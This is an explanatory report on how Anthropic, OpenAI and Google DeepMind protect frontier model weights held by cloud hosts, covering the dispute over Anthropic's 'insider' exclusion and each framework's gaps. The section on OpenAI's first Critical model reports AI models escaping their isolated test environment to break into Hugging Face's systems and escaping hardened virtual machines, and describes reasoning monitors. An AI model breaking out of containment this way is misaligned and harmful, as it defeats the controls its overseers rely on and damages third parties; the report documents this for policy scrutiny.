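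He did not think Anthropic had been especially reckless, and he was not sure that good security at Anthropic would be good for the world. He argued that companies have less reason to spend a fortune racing to build a model if rivals can steal it, and that weak security lets outsiders find out what a secretive developer has made. He called weak security "the poor man's auditing agreement" and agreed that it was a terrible one. He wrote that his concern was "the RSP meaning anything at all". He had long thought Anthropic's security commitments were unrealistically ambitious, and he wanted people to stop relying on them if Anthropic was not going to keep them.

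Habryka had sent Anthropic a version of the argument one or two months before publishing his post, and Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies' safety commitments, had raised the issue publicly more than two months before the post. Habryka published after Anthropic announced its partnership with Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia. *AI 143 Everything Everywhere All at Once*, a news round-up from that week, noted that Anthropic could contract for up to a gigawatt of additional capacity and now had separate technical arrangements with Google, with Amazon, and with Microsoft and Nvidia together.

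Habryka tidied up his message and posted it because Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had expressed concern about the security of Microsoft's data centres. In a postscript, he added that he understood Microsoft's security to be substantially worse than Google's or Amazon's, and guessed that many groups without a state's capabilities could now access Claude's weights. If true, this would be a more serious breach than the one in his main argument. Anthropic's promise plainly covers attacks by ordinary criminal groups, so nobody would need to decide who counts as an insider. But he offered only Microsoft's reputation as evidence, and wrote that he was "really not confident".

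### What Anthropic replied

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, made an account on the forum to respond. "We do extend ASL-3 protections to all of our deployment environments," he wrote, adding that this included cloud environments. He said Anthropic had made no exceptions for the hosts Habryka named, but that he could not discuss specific partnerships.

Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights even with its own executives' support. He agreed that, if so, Anthropic was keeping its promise. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 update resolved the concern because it excluded sophisticated insiders. Clinton also made some short comments off the record.

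Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said more directly that the threat Habryka described was "out of scope for our RSP". He thought the last page of the policy, where Anthropic explains the May update, made that clear.

These replies are consistent, but they commit Anthropic to less than Clinton's first comment seemed to. If ASL-3 excludes a class of people, Anthropic can apply it at every host and still be exposed to that class. The reply about the May update works only if the hosts' staff are in the excluded class, and in that case Clinton's assurance about cloud environments doesn't answer Habryka.

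### Whether a host's staff are "insiders"

Anthropic did not define "insider" in the glossary of its policy. Karnofsky took it to mean people with authorised access, whoever employs them. He looked up the term and found that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, defines it similarly. He also thought the category made practical sense, because it is hard to protect anything from people who are allowed to use it, and a company has its own reasons to keep that group small and vet its members.

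He then searched RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* and reported results that partly counted against his argument. In one place, the report describes insider threats with the words "e.g., company employees", which allows for other insiders, but almost everywhere else it mentions only employees.

Habryka thought "insiders" meant Anthropic's employees or at most its contractors. He had asked between 5 and 15 people, many with some background in security, and said nobody outside Anthropic had found Karnofsky's reading natural. Stein-Perlman was among those who agreed with him. Habryka got the same answer from Claude and Gemini, but this is weak evidence because a chatbot's answer depends a good deal on how the user asks. He thought there was a 75 per cent chance that a neutral third party would side with him, and he was willing to bet on it.

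The wording of the policy favours Habryka. Anthropic attached its footnote about insiders to the words "internal employees", and in the changelog it justified the exclusion by citing the small number of employees who could steal the weights. Its baseline security standard put the insider risk programme under "Workforce" and vendors under "Supply chain". Karnofsky's best textual argument is that the footnote sorts insiders by their access, not their employer. But that distinguishes between kinds of insider without settling who is an insider.

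Anthropic had used the word "insider" about its partners once, when it listed protections against insider threats among the controls it required of them. This presumably meant the partners' own staff, so the word can cover people at a host. But Anthropic mentioned those staff as a threat the host must guard against, which gives little reason to think it had decided to exclude them.

Karnofsky's practical argument is also weaker for a host than for Anthropic. Amazon has good reason to vet its technicians, because it would lose customers if one of them stole the weights, but vetting doesn't help if the executives in charge of it want the weights themselves.

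Habryka and the people he asked had assumed that 50 to 100 people would count as sophisticated insiders, but he estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000. Both figures are guesses, but the larger one would undermine Anthropic's reason for the exclusion, which was that few people could carry out such a theft. Karnofsky did not accept the larger figure. He expected the definition to cover more people inside Anthropic than outside it, and did not think that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

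Anthropic's rules let the company settle questions like this itself. Where the policy is "unintentionally ambiguous", Anthropic follows the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive and aims to clarify the wording in the next update. Habryka was reluctant to call the wording ambiguous and thought Anthropic's reading was wrong. But if the officer read "insider" as Karnofsky did, Anthropic could say that it had followed its policy, and no outside body had the authority to overrule it.

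### Access to the weights or to the machines

Habryka also disputed Karnofsky's remark about authorised access. He replied that authorisation was irrelevant, because security rules exist to stop people from doing things they are not authorised to do. Anthropic had defined a sophisticated insider as someone with access to "systems that process model weights". Under that definition, a technician who can open the server qualifies, even without permission to see the weights.

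Karnofsky said he had in fact been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He had asked around at Anthropic and was still not sure why the footnote put it differently. His clarification changes who is exempt:

| Who counts as an insider | What makes an insider "sophisticated" | Host's technician with access only to the machines | Host's employee with authorised access to the weights |
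|---|---|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own people (Habryka) | Makes no difference to host staff | Covered, if working for an espionage team | Covered, if working for an espionage team |
| Host's staff as well | Access to the machines (the footnote's wording) | Not covered | Not covered |
| Host's staff as well | Authorised access to the weights (Karnofsky) | Covered | Not covered |

If host staff are insiders and the footnote is read literally, Anthropic has promised nothing about the people at its hosts who are best placed to steal the weights. Karnofsky's stricter version puts most of the hosts' staff back in scope, since few of them can have authorised access to Claude's weights. Habryka said this made his original post relevant again, because data centre managers and executives without authorised access were no longer exempt.

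Karnofsky did not dispute that such people were in scope. He said his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, including partner employees with physical access to the machines, but that this was not his call and he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought Anthropic was unlikely to be that well protected but did not know how to take the question further, and the exchange ended there.

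By then the argument had shifted from the meaning of a word to mainly whether a host's technicians could in practice get the weights out. If Karnofsky's reading is right, Anthropic kept its promise only if they could not. Anthropic should have had an answer on file, since its clause on third-party environments required one. But it promised to publish only summaries of its Safeguards Reports, without sensitive details.

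Habryka was also surprised that anyone at a host might have authorised access to the weights. He wondered whether Anthropic would not consider it a security incident if Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, or Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, downloaded Claude to a personal computer. Karnofsky answered that leaving an attacker out of the ASL-3 standard does not mean Anthropic would ignore a theft. Habryka accepted the distinction, since a person may have permission to use the weights on one machine but not to copy them to another. He still thought that tens or hundreds of people outside Anthropic had the opportunity and a motive to take them.

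His own reading has a gap too. A technician at a host who acts alone to steal the weights and sell them is neither an internal employee of Anthropic nor part of a corporate espionage team, and so is in scope only as some kind of criminal hacker. Anthropic evidently did not write the list with its hosts' staff in mind, and neither reading fits them well.

### An exception that Anthropic did not use

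Amazon, Google and Microsoft might also fall under the exception for about ten very capable non-state groups. Habryka had anticipated this defence, and people he consulted thought it highly unlikely to work. No state would back the theft, the thieves would not need new attacks built on zero-days, and a list that included Amazon and Google would be hard to limit to about ten groups.

The exception fits Google better than Habryka allowed. Anthropic excluded groups according to what they are capable of, so it does not matter whether this theft would require a zero-day, and Google has had a team dedicated to finding zero-days since 2014. Anthropic's reason for the exception also fits, because a stolen copy of Claude would hardly make Google more likely to build a biological weapon. Habryka's point about the numbers is stronger. If every company with comparable hacking skill belongs on the list,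 there are probably more than ten.

Nobody from Anthropic relied on this exception in the discussion. It does not stretch the word "insider", but it would cover only the largest hosts. A start-up such as Volta has far fewer resources than a state, so its staff would remain in scope.

### What a host's engineers can reach

One commenter on the forum disputed that physical access is enough, arguing that competent cloud companies design their systems so that individual operators cannot get round the controls even if they can walk into the building. The commenter cited AWS's Nitro System, the hardware and software that run customers' workloads on Amazon's servers. AWS says the design has "zero operator access", meaning that no AWS employee, however senior, can access customers' data, and that there is no master account for emergencies or maintenance. NCC Group, a security consultancy, had reviewed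 the design and found "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise these security claims".

Habryka agreed that nobody could simply walk up to a server and take the data. But he thought data-centre hardware could not yet withstand people with unlimited access to it, and pointed out that such attacks have a long history. He believed a mildly sophisticated team with that kind of access to a typical rack running Claude could read the weights.

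The two were partly talking about different attackers. NCC Group's finding is good evidence that Nitro protects against a rogue employee, who has to work within a system the company designed to keep employees out. Habryka's attacker is the company itself, or at least a senior executive who can direct its staff and tell their supervisors not to intervene. A customer relies on AWS to build the system as described and to keep running it that way. On Bedrock, AWS also runs the serving software, so the operator and the user of the machine are both parts of Amazon. A review of Nitro is also not evidence about Google's or Microsoft's clouds, although the commenter meant AWS as one example of a competent provider.

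In an earlier discussion on the forum, a sceptic had raised a more general objection: customers routinely use clouds they cannot fully verify, and reduce the risk with other controls, such as guarded buildings and keys that the system releases only when needed. The sceptic argued that if Anthropic had worked hard to confirm that Amazon's procedures could stop insiders, the risk might be much lower than Habryka assumed, and complained that Habryka had not analysed those controls. Habryka offered to bet at two to one on what an independent expert would conclude. He also said that he had discussed the issue with one or two Anthropic employees, who were not up to date on the details but did not seem to think the company was likely to be robust against senior people at its hosts.

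The sceptic had found the weakest part of the case, which was that Habryka had no evidence about the controls at any particular host. He knew a good deal about computer security in general, but the reactions of a few employees who were not up to date do not fill this gap. Anthropic did not supply the evidence either, though Clinton had a reasonable excuse, since a detailed account of the defences could help an attacker. As a result, nobody outside the companies could tell whether Anthropic was meeting its standard for protection against the people who run its hosts' machines.

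### Whether a host would try it

Karnofsky doubted that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had teams whose job was to steal from partners, and thought their executives were unlikely to approve such theft, at least until AI became far more capable. He worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups, and believed that security good enough to stop most opportunistic attackers would contain that threat.

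Habryka estimated a 50 per cent chance, roughly, that at least one of the three companies had a corporate espionage team capable of the theft. He saw about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would think trying to steal a competitor's weights was worth the risk within the next year. He compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which was also a crime with enormous costs for the company.

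A critic on Twitter objected that getting caught would cost Microsoft far more than it could gain, and that executives would go to prison. Habryka replied with a hypothetical case in which 30 per cent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing Claude's weights makes this 10 percentage points more likely, and the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent. The expected gain is then 3 per cent of the company's value (0.3 × 0.1), so the theft is profitable on average unless getting caught would wipe out more than 30 per cent of that value. The calculation leaves out the prison sentences. Habryka made up the figures to describe a situation he thought could arise within months, and he agreed that the theft looked like a bad bet at the time.

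Habryka pointed out that Anthropic's promise covered certain types of attackers, whether or not they were likely to attack. These estimates therefore do not settle whether Anthropic kept its promise, though they matter for how much to worry. Even if Karnofsky is right that no such team exists today, a host could assemble one from engineers it already employs.

### What became of the definition

Habryka suggested three ways to repair the policy, in order of preference. Anthropic could add an explicit exception for major hosts, choose a word other than "insider" for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define the term. Each would have made the promise clearer, but none would have required more of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Under the first, Anthropic would no longer have promised to defend against the largest hosts' staff at all. Habryka thought it was fine for Anthropic not to defend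 against its major American competitors for the time being, as long as it said so.

Karnofsky said he would advocate for a clarification or revision in the next version, and that he had come to doubt that so much specific detail belonged in the policy. Anthropic dropped both the list of attackers and the footnote on insiders in version 3.0, released in February 2026. It therefore never clarified in the policy whether a host's staff are insiders under ASL-3.

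Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still uses the word "insiders" without defining it. Anthropic plans to search its own development logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". For the whole industry, it recommends that once AI can automate research, even "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" should gain little help in causing a catastrophe. "Other insiders" could include a host's engineers. But the measures Anthropic suggests are internal rules and controls on "employees and contractors", including the chief executive, and a developer cannot impose those on Google's staff.

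The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states that the ASL-3 protections, which include controls against the theft of weights, still apply to Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. The policy no longer lists the attackers those controls should stop, so readers have to check the Risk Reports to learn whether a host's technicians are among those attackers.

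## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and weights on rented infrastructure

OpenAI first published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The framework does not list the attackers that OpenAI's security should stop. Anthropic had made such a list, which is why Habryka could accuse it of breaking its promise. OpenAI does promise security practices, several of which could apply in a data centre that another company owns, but it does not name any cloud host or explain what a host must do.

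The latest published version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI uses it to track three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability makes a known kind of severe harm significantly more likely, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model with Critical capability creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

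When a model reaches OpenAI's High capability threshold, OpenAI requires security controls during development, but safeguards against misuse need not be in place until release. A High model being trained on rented chips therefore needs protection, a case that Anthropic's clause on third-party environments leaves unclear. For self-improvement, security controls are the only safeguard OpenAI requires at that threshold.

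### The security practices in Appendix C.3

OpenAI lists these controls as sixteen practices in Appendix C.3. Many concern its own staff and software. For example, employees must log in with multi-factor authentication from managed devices, and on-call staff must watch the security logs around the clock. Five of the practices could apply to a cloud company that hosts the weights.

| Practice | How it could apply to a host | What OpenAI leaves open |
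|---|---|---|
| Layered defences, including "physical and datacenter security" | Where OpenAI rents, the host supplies the guards, locks and cameras | How strong they must be, and who checks |
| Access limited to what a person's job requires | A host's technician can repair a server without seeing the weights | Whether the rule covers people OpenAI does not employ |
| Continuous vetting and monitoring of third-party suppliers | A cloud host is a supplier | What a supplier must show, and what happens if it fails |
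| Regular validation of controls by outside auditors | Auditors could visit the host's data centre | Whether they have to |
| Threat models that cover external and internal threats | OpenAI could treat the host's staff as a threat | Whether it does |

The practice on suppliers is the closest OpenAI comes to a rule about hosts. Its heading, "Software Supply Chain Integrity", suggests that OpenAI mainly had third-party code in mind, but the text also covers hardware and suppliers in general. The duty to vet suppliers falls on OpenAI, not on the host. A host might have to answer questions to win OpenAI's business, and Microsoft or Amazon would pass any ordinary test of a reputable supplier.

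An audit may also not cover the cloud host. OpenAI lists SOC 2, a common type of security audit, among the standards its practices align with. A company can have its SOC 2 auditor exclude its cloud provider's controls, so readers have to rely on the provider's own audit for those. OpenAI does not say in the framework whether its audits cover its hosts' controls.

### Examples or requirements

OpenAI opens Appendix C by calling its contents "illustrative examples" and warns against treating the safeguards as "a definitive or comprehensive list". But in C.3 it writes, "We will require the following practices for High capability models." OpenAI could skip vetting suppliers for a particular model and still follow its framework if the opening governs, but not if the sentence in C.3 does.

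The stricter reading, that C.3 sets requirements, has better support. In the main text, OpenAI requires security controls that meet the C.3 standard for High models in all three categories, which would be odd if C.3 held only suggestions. OpenAI also describes the tables in the two earlier parts of the appendix as examples it "could consider", but doesn't use such wording in C.3. Both statements can be true if the practices are a minimum to which OpenAI may add. The main evidence against the stricter reading is the appendix's title, "Illustrative safeguards, controls, and efficacy assessments", which covers the security controls in C.3.

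But the stricter reading constrains OpenAI less than it seems to, because OpenAI could satisfy most of the practices in very different ways. For example, a fence and a locked door count as two layers of physical security. An outsider could show that OpenAI had broken the rule only if a host had almost no security.

OpenAI has also left itself a lot of room to decide what to do about a weak host. Before it releases a High model, it compiles a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen and the controls meant to prevent each one. A committee of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the report and can recommend other conditions for the release, so it could advise against putting a model on a particular cloud. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision, with or without the group, though the board may reverse it.

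If a host's security turns out to be poor after the release, the framework sets no specific response. OpenAI promises to review safeguards that do not seem to be working, and to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" where it confirms a violation of the framework. Such action could range from a phone call to removing the weights.

Changing hosts might at least trigger a new review. The framework applies again when OpenAI significantly changes how it deploys an existing model and the old Safeguards Report no longer fits. OpenAI's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, publishing its weights and adding significant features. Moving a model to Bedrock, where Amazon runs the serving software, seems to matter at least as much for the security of the weights as adding a feature. But OpenAI's examples don't include a change of host, and the Safety Advisory Group decides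 unclear cases.

### What a critic asked for

Zach Stein-Perlman, who later raised the problem of Anthropic's hosts, found OpenAI's approach to security "disappointing but not surprising". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he asked for transparent external audits or, failing that, the results of penetration tests and statements about which attacks OpenAI could withstand. He also wanted OpenAI to report security incidents, which he said it had declined to do, and to have a plan that would at least keep RAND's SL5 achievable. He suggested firmer principles, such as making it really hard for even OpenAI's staff to download the weights.

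His most relevant request for hosts was that OpenAI list which attackers it planned to resist and which it did not, as Anthropic's policy did. An outsider could then ask whether the list included a technician at Microsoft. OpenAI writes only that its practices protect against "external and internal adversaries", and nobody can show that to be false without knowing which adversaries it means. A company has reasons to prefer the vaguer wording. Anthropic published a list, was publicly accused of not living up to it, and dropped it three months later.

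OpenAI does not appear to have answered Stein-Perlman publicly. C.3 already met a small part of his first request by providing for outside auditors and public summaries of their findings, but OpenAI writes the summaries.

### The compliance framework of May 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May and wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how it handles the most serious risks.

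OpenAI comes close to promising something about hosts in one sentence of the new document: "Physical security of hosting infrastructure is protected by access controls and inspections." This covers the building where the weights are, whoever owns it, and a regulator could ask whether an inspection took place. But OpenAI does not say who does the inspecting. It might send its own people into Microsoft's data centres, or Microsoft might inspect itself and forward a certificate. OpenAI also does not say how often inspections happen or what follows if a site fails one.

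In the same entry, OpenAI promises to encrypt the weights "at rest and in transit", meaning in storage and while moving between machines. The entry includes no promise to encrypt them while the model is running, when a host's staff have their best chance of copying them.

The entry's title, "Protection of unreleased model weights", is ambiguous. If a model counts as released once customers can use it, the entry covers only models that OpenAI has not launched yet, which excludes nearly every copy on a cloud marketplace. If "unreleased" means that OpenAI has not published the weights for download, the entry covers every model whose weights it keeps private, including those on Bedrock. The second meaning fits the rest of the document better, because OpenAI writes that its processes apply mainly to models it has deployed externally, and it would make little sense to promise security for those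 models only until launch. OpenAI also commits its general security programme to protecting model weights, and that commitment does not use the word "unreleased".

OpenAI is clearer about insiders than Anthropic was. It promises to screen and train its "Personnel (employees and contractors)". An Amazon technician is not an OpenAI employee, and OpenAI can hardly screen and train Amazon's workforce, so "contractors" presumably means individuals who work for OpenAI on contract. On this definition, host staff are outsiders. That has one advantage for the public. Anthropic could argue that its exclusion of sophisticated insiders took in some of its hosts' staff, but OpenAI has excluded nobody, and its promise to prevent unauthorised access applies to a technician at a host as much as to a hacker. The disadvantage is that its measures against insiders do not reach the people who can open the servers.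 (Microsoft's staff are a harder case, because Microsoft has contractual rights to use OpenAI's models, so some of their access may be authorised.)

Two of OpenAI's own companies, one for the United States and one for the European Union, are responsible for carrying out the framework. If OpenAI finds that it is not following the EU code, it promises to draft and carry out a remediation plan. This is firmer than the "corrective action" in the Preparedness Framework, but a cloud host has no role in the plan unless OpenAI assigns it one.

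Some of these gaps may exist because both frameworks came out when Microsoft was the main outside company selling access to OpenAI's models, before Bedrock or Google Cloud offered them. OpenAI wrote in May that it would update the compliance framework as its processes changed, and putting its weights on two more competitors' machines seems a good reason to do so.

### A firmer promise about sites abroad

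Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI works with governments that want AI infrastructure built on its technology. In its security paper for the programme, OpenAI promises to oversee all personnel with access to its models and adds, "No individual or entity will gain such access without our direct approval." The word "entity" covers companies and government agencies, so a local data-centre operator could not give its own engineers access to the weights without OpenAI's approval.

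OpenAI also warns in the paper that the risks of some advanced models may be "incompatible with certain deployment environments", and promises to evaluate the risks before it deploys each new model. It does not describe an environment that would fail this evaluation. But it does acknowledge that where a model runs can be a reason not to deploy it there, which is only implicit in the Preparedness Framework.

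The difference probably comes from the audience. OpenAI describes its contacts with US government bodies, including export control authorities, and had to persuade them that American technology would be safe at foreign sites. However, the sentence about approval isn't limited to foreign sites. Read literally, it would also apply to Microsoft's sites in Iowa, although the paper is about partnerships with other countries.

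It also has the weakness that Habryka and Karnofsky argued over. OpenAI can refuse to approve someone's access, but a technician who can open the server can try to gain access without approval. OpenAI mentions monitoring, auditing and hardware-backed security as ways to enforce its decisions. It links to its earlier post, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, which lists six measures OpenAI would like to see, including confidential computing, guarantees that keep a cloud's customers apart, and better physical security for data centres. OpenAI wrote there that achieving these at the scale of advanced AI would take research and investment. The technology that could make its approval necessary in practice was therefore not yet fully available.

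### The first Critical model

In July 2026, during internal tests of their hacking skills, OpenAI models escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a site for sharing AI models. Separately, a few weeks later, Astra, a model still in development, had done so well in its tests that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) first reported this on 7 August.

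By 1 September OpenAI was sure that Astra warranted a Critical rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that when experts tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. One attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine, and another gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical.

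A copy of a model like this stolen from a host could do more damage than a copy of an earlier model, and attackers with similar models will be better at breaking the software barriers that cloud companies rely on to keep customers apart. Those barriers commonly include virtual machines. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a post from October, lists "Escaping hardened virtual machines" among the findings of its AI red-teamers in the company's research systems. The finding does not show that a model could escape from Amazon's version, but NCC Group reviewed Amazon's Nitro System before attackers of this kind existed.

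In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had to block two routes to severe harm: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions itself. Most of the safeguards it announced for Astra address these routes rather than theft of the weights, although a thief would get past most of the protections against malicious users.

OpenAI also strengthened the protection of the weights. In its 7 August announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, adds that the company protected Astra's checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training, with encryption and stricter access controls. OpenAI published no technical details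 that would let an outsider judge how strong these protections are against a host.

OpenAI presented all of these weight protections as measures for its internal work. Its *Safety overview* (2026), the summary it published at launch, also places checkpoint encryption under "internal development and deployment". But "internal" describes who uses the model, and another company may own the machines. In that case, OpenAI's internal safeguards also protect weights on a partner's premises, and a technician who stole a drive could do little with the encrypted checkpoints without the key.

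OpenAI can do this where it rents the machines and runs its own software on them, but it needs the host's cooperation on a marketplace where the host's software loads the weights. OpenAI did not extend the new weight protections to any partner that serves its models in any of its August and September posts.

The Astra safeguard that OpenAI explicitly extended to outside use is a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. It covers all tool use in "our external deployment of Astra", but OpenAI did not explain whether that includes requests that a cloud partner handles for its own customers. Either way, this kind of monitor detects misbehavior by the model and would not detect someone copying the model's weights.

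On 7 August, OpenAI said it would give "recommended security controls" to third-party testing partners so that they could run riskier evaluations safely. Although these controls are only recommended, they go further than anything OpenAI announced for cloud hosts, which may hold the weights themselves.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 18 August the company required its highest level of security for all work involving Astra, and that a significant number of tasks were still on hold because they did not meet it. OpenAI said the effort had come at great cost and had delayed its research. It applied this strict requirement to the environments in which it trains and tests models. It announced no similar rule for hosts, under which a partner's data centre would receive no Astra weights until it met the same standard.

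### The rewrite that had not appeared

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical model and added, "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". The security controls in C.3 cover only High models, so that update was the natural place to add stricter controls, and perhaps to mention hosts for the first time.

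On 18 August, while Astra's status was still uncertain, OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring its new safeguards together and to reflect "the environments in which they operate". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this more strongly, as a rewrite already in progress. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the old text no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. OpenAI then rated Astra Critical and released it without publishing a new version of the framework.

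No new version appears to have come out by early December 2026 either. OpenAI's 28 September post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, covers the evidence a developer should have before it continues a large training run. In it, OpenAI said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers safeguards from research to public release. Judging by EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the November post deals with sandboxes, monitoring, safety reviews and a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. The EconoTimes article mentions neither cloud hosts nor a new version of the framework. It also reported that OpenAI had rated a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity and High for self-improvement, both thresholds from version 2 of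 the framework.

Whether OpenAI broke its commitment depends on which sentence of the framework one applies. The "We expect" sentence is a forecast that proved wrong. A firmer rule requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused the work that fell short of its new requirements, continued some smaller-scale work that met them, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. It probably followed the rule if writing the controls down internally counts as specifying them. Outsiders cannot check, because OpenAI has not published a Critical standard the way it published C.3.

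Because of the delay, C.3 remains the only published list of security practices under the Preparedness Framework, even for models above the threshold it was written for. The promised version could cover hosts if "the environments in which they operate" includes a partner's data centre, but OpenAI used that phrase in a post about its own research systems.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals, calls for rules that would make developers, inference providers, deployers and users all "secure the systems they control", which OpenAI's own frameworks do not do. It defines inference providers as services that host and run AI models, which describes Amazon's role on Bedrock. Under such a rule, Amazon would have its own duty to secure its servers and serving software, whatever OpenAI had promised about the weights. The rule would work less well where control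 is split, as when OpenAI runs the software in someone else's building, because each company could point to the part the other controls.

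## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework when the developer owns the cloud

Google trains the Gemini models and owns one of the three big American clouds, so the company that made the safety promise also runs the machines that hold most copies of Gemini's weights. Habryka and Karnofsky argued about whether a cloud host's staff counted as Anthropic insiders, but a Google engineer in a Google data centre is plainly a Google insider. Google can also tighten security in its own data centres without renegotiating a contract.

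Owning the cloud also has a drawback. Anthropic can compare hosts and, with some difficulty, leave a bad one. If Google's safety staff found a data centre with weak security, they would have to persuade their own colleagues to fix it, and no outside company would have a contract to enforce. Google also sells a version of Gemini that runs on machines in other organisations' buildings, where it is again unclear whether the developer's framework binds the host.

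Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out on 17 April and was still the newest edition five months later, according to *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026). Earlier editions made promises in the name of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, but this one makes them in the name of "Google". The change may be only stylistic, but it makes it harder to argue that the promises don't cover the cloud division.

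Google describes how it protects weights on its own systems. It applies "Google's common security infrastructure" and submits "security infrastructure at Google" to penetration tests and other assessments. But its rule for deciding whether a model may go ahead concerns the security applied to "the model weights" and does not specify where they are. On a plain reading, the rule covers a copy in a customer's machine room, but the testing Google describes may not. The framework does not mention partner sites or set any requirements for the organisations that run them.

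### A security level for each threshold

Google built the framework around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google took no precautions. Google recommends a security level on RAND's scale for each CCL.

| Critical Capability Level | What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's reason for going no higher |
|---|---|---|---|
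| CBRN uplift 1 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) | Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm | 2+ | Those people are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe harm | 2+ | Automated defences and social adaptation can limit the damage |
| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | 2+ | The harm is slower and society can defend itself |
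| Machine learning R&D acceleration 1 | Substantially speed up AI progress compared with historical rates | 3 | The speed-up will come from whole systems, not from the weights alone |
| Machine learning R&D automation 1 | Replace any Google team working on better AI, at about the same cost | 4 | None, but the whole field must adopt the level |

Google's reason for the weapons threshold has the same weakness as Anthropic's case for excluding insiders, because a thief could post the weights online, where anyone could get them. Google notes that a leak of such weights "could be highly damaging".

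Google reached these levels in stages. Version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, was a pilot. Version 2.0, from February 2025, added a recommended security level for each CCL (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explained that version 3.0, released that September, added the threshold for manipulation and extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities. In version 3.1, Google raised the recommended level for the misuse thresholds from SL2 to "Security Level 2+". The framework's change log includes this increase, but the note on version 3.1 that Google added to the 2025 announcement does not.

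Security Level 2+ is Google's own invention. It takes RAND's SL2 as a baseline and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Google gives these examples:

- teams dedicated to insider risk
- background checks and identity checks for people with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- sandboxes for processing untrusted inputs
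- red-teaming that imitates well-resourced attackers
- active searches for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour

RAND's SL3 also targets insiders and criminal groups, so the new level covers much the same attackers. The difference seems to be how hard Google tries to stop them. At its own Level 3, Google adds measures to prevent "unilateral access", meaning access by one person acting alone. At Level 2+, a background check may screen out a bad candidate, but nothing on the list would stop an employee who passed it and later decided to copy the weights.

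Some of these measures are easier than others to apply when the weights are hosted outside Google's buildings. Google can check the training data before the weights leave, and it can build sandboxes into the software. But background checks depend on whoever employs the technicians, and round-the-clock response requires someone to watch the machines, which Google can hardly do remotely at an air-gapped site. Physical protection matters most in a building Google does not control, but Google first mentions "enhanced data center security" in its description of Level 4.

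The framework does not define "insider". This matters little while the weights stay in Google's own data centres, but for a copy on a customer's premises, it leaves open whether the customer's staff are insiders, outsiders or neither. Google also adopts only RAND's goals and principles, not its lists of concrete measures, so someone outside Google cannot use those lists to check which required measures a site is missing.

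### The rule for going ahead

A model that reaches none of Google's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) automatically counts as acceptable for further development and release, and the recommended security levels do not apply to it. Once a model reaches a CCL, Google has to consider the security of the model's weights. One way to meet this requirement is to protect the weights at the recommended level.

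Google can also proceed if it "otherwise" assesses that the security is adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities or risks. It can also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks, in which case the weights would no longer need to be secured.

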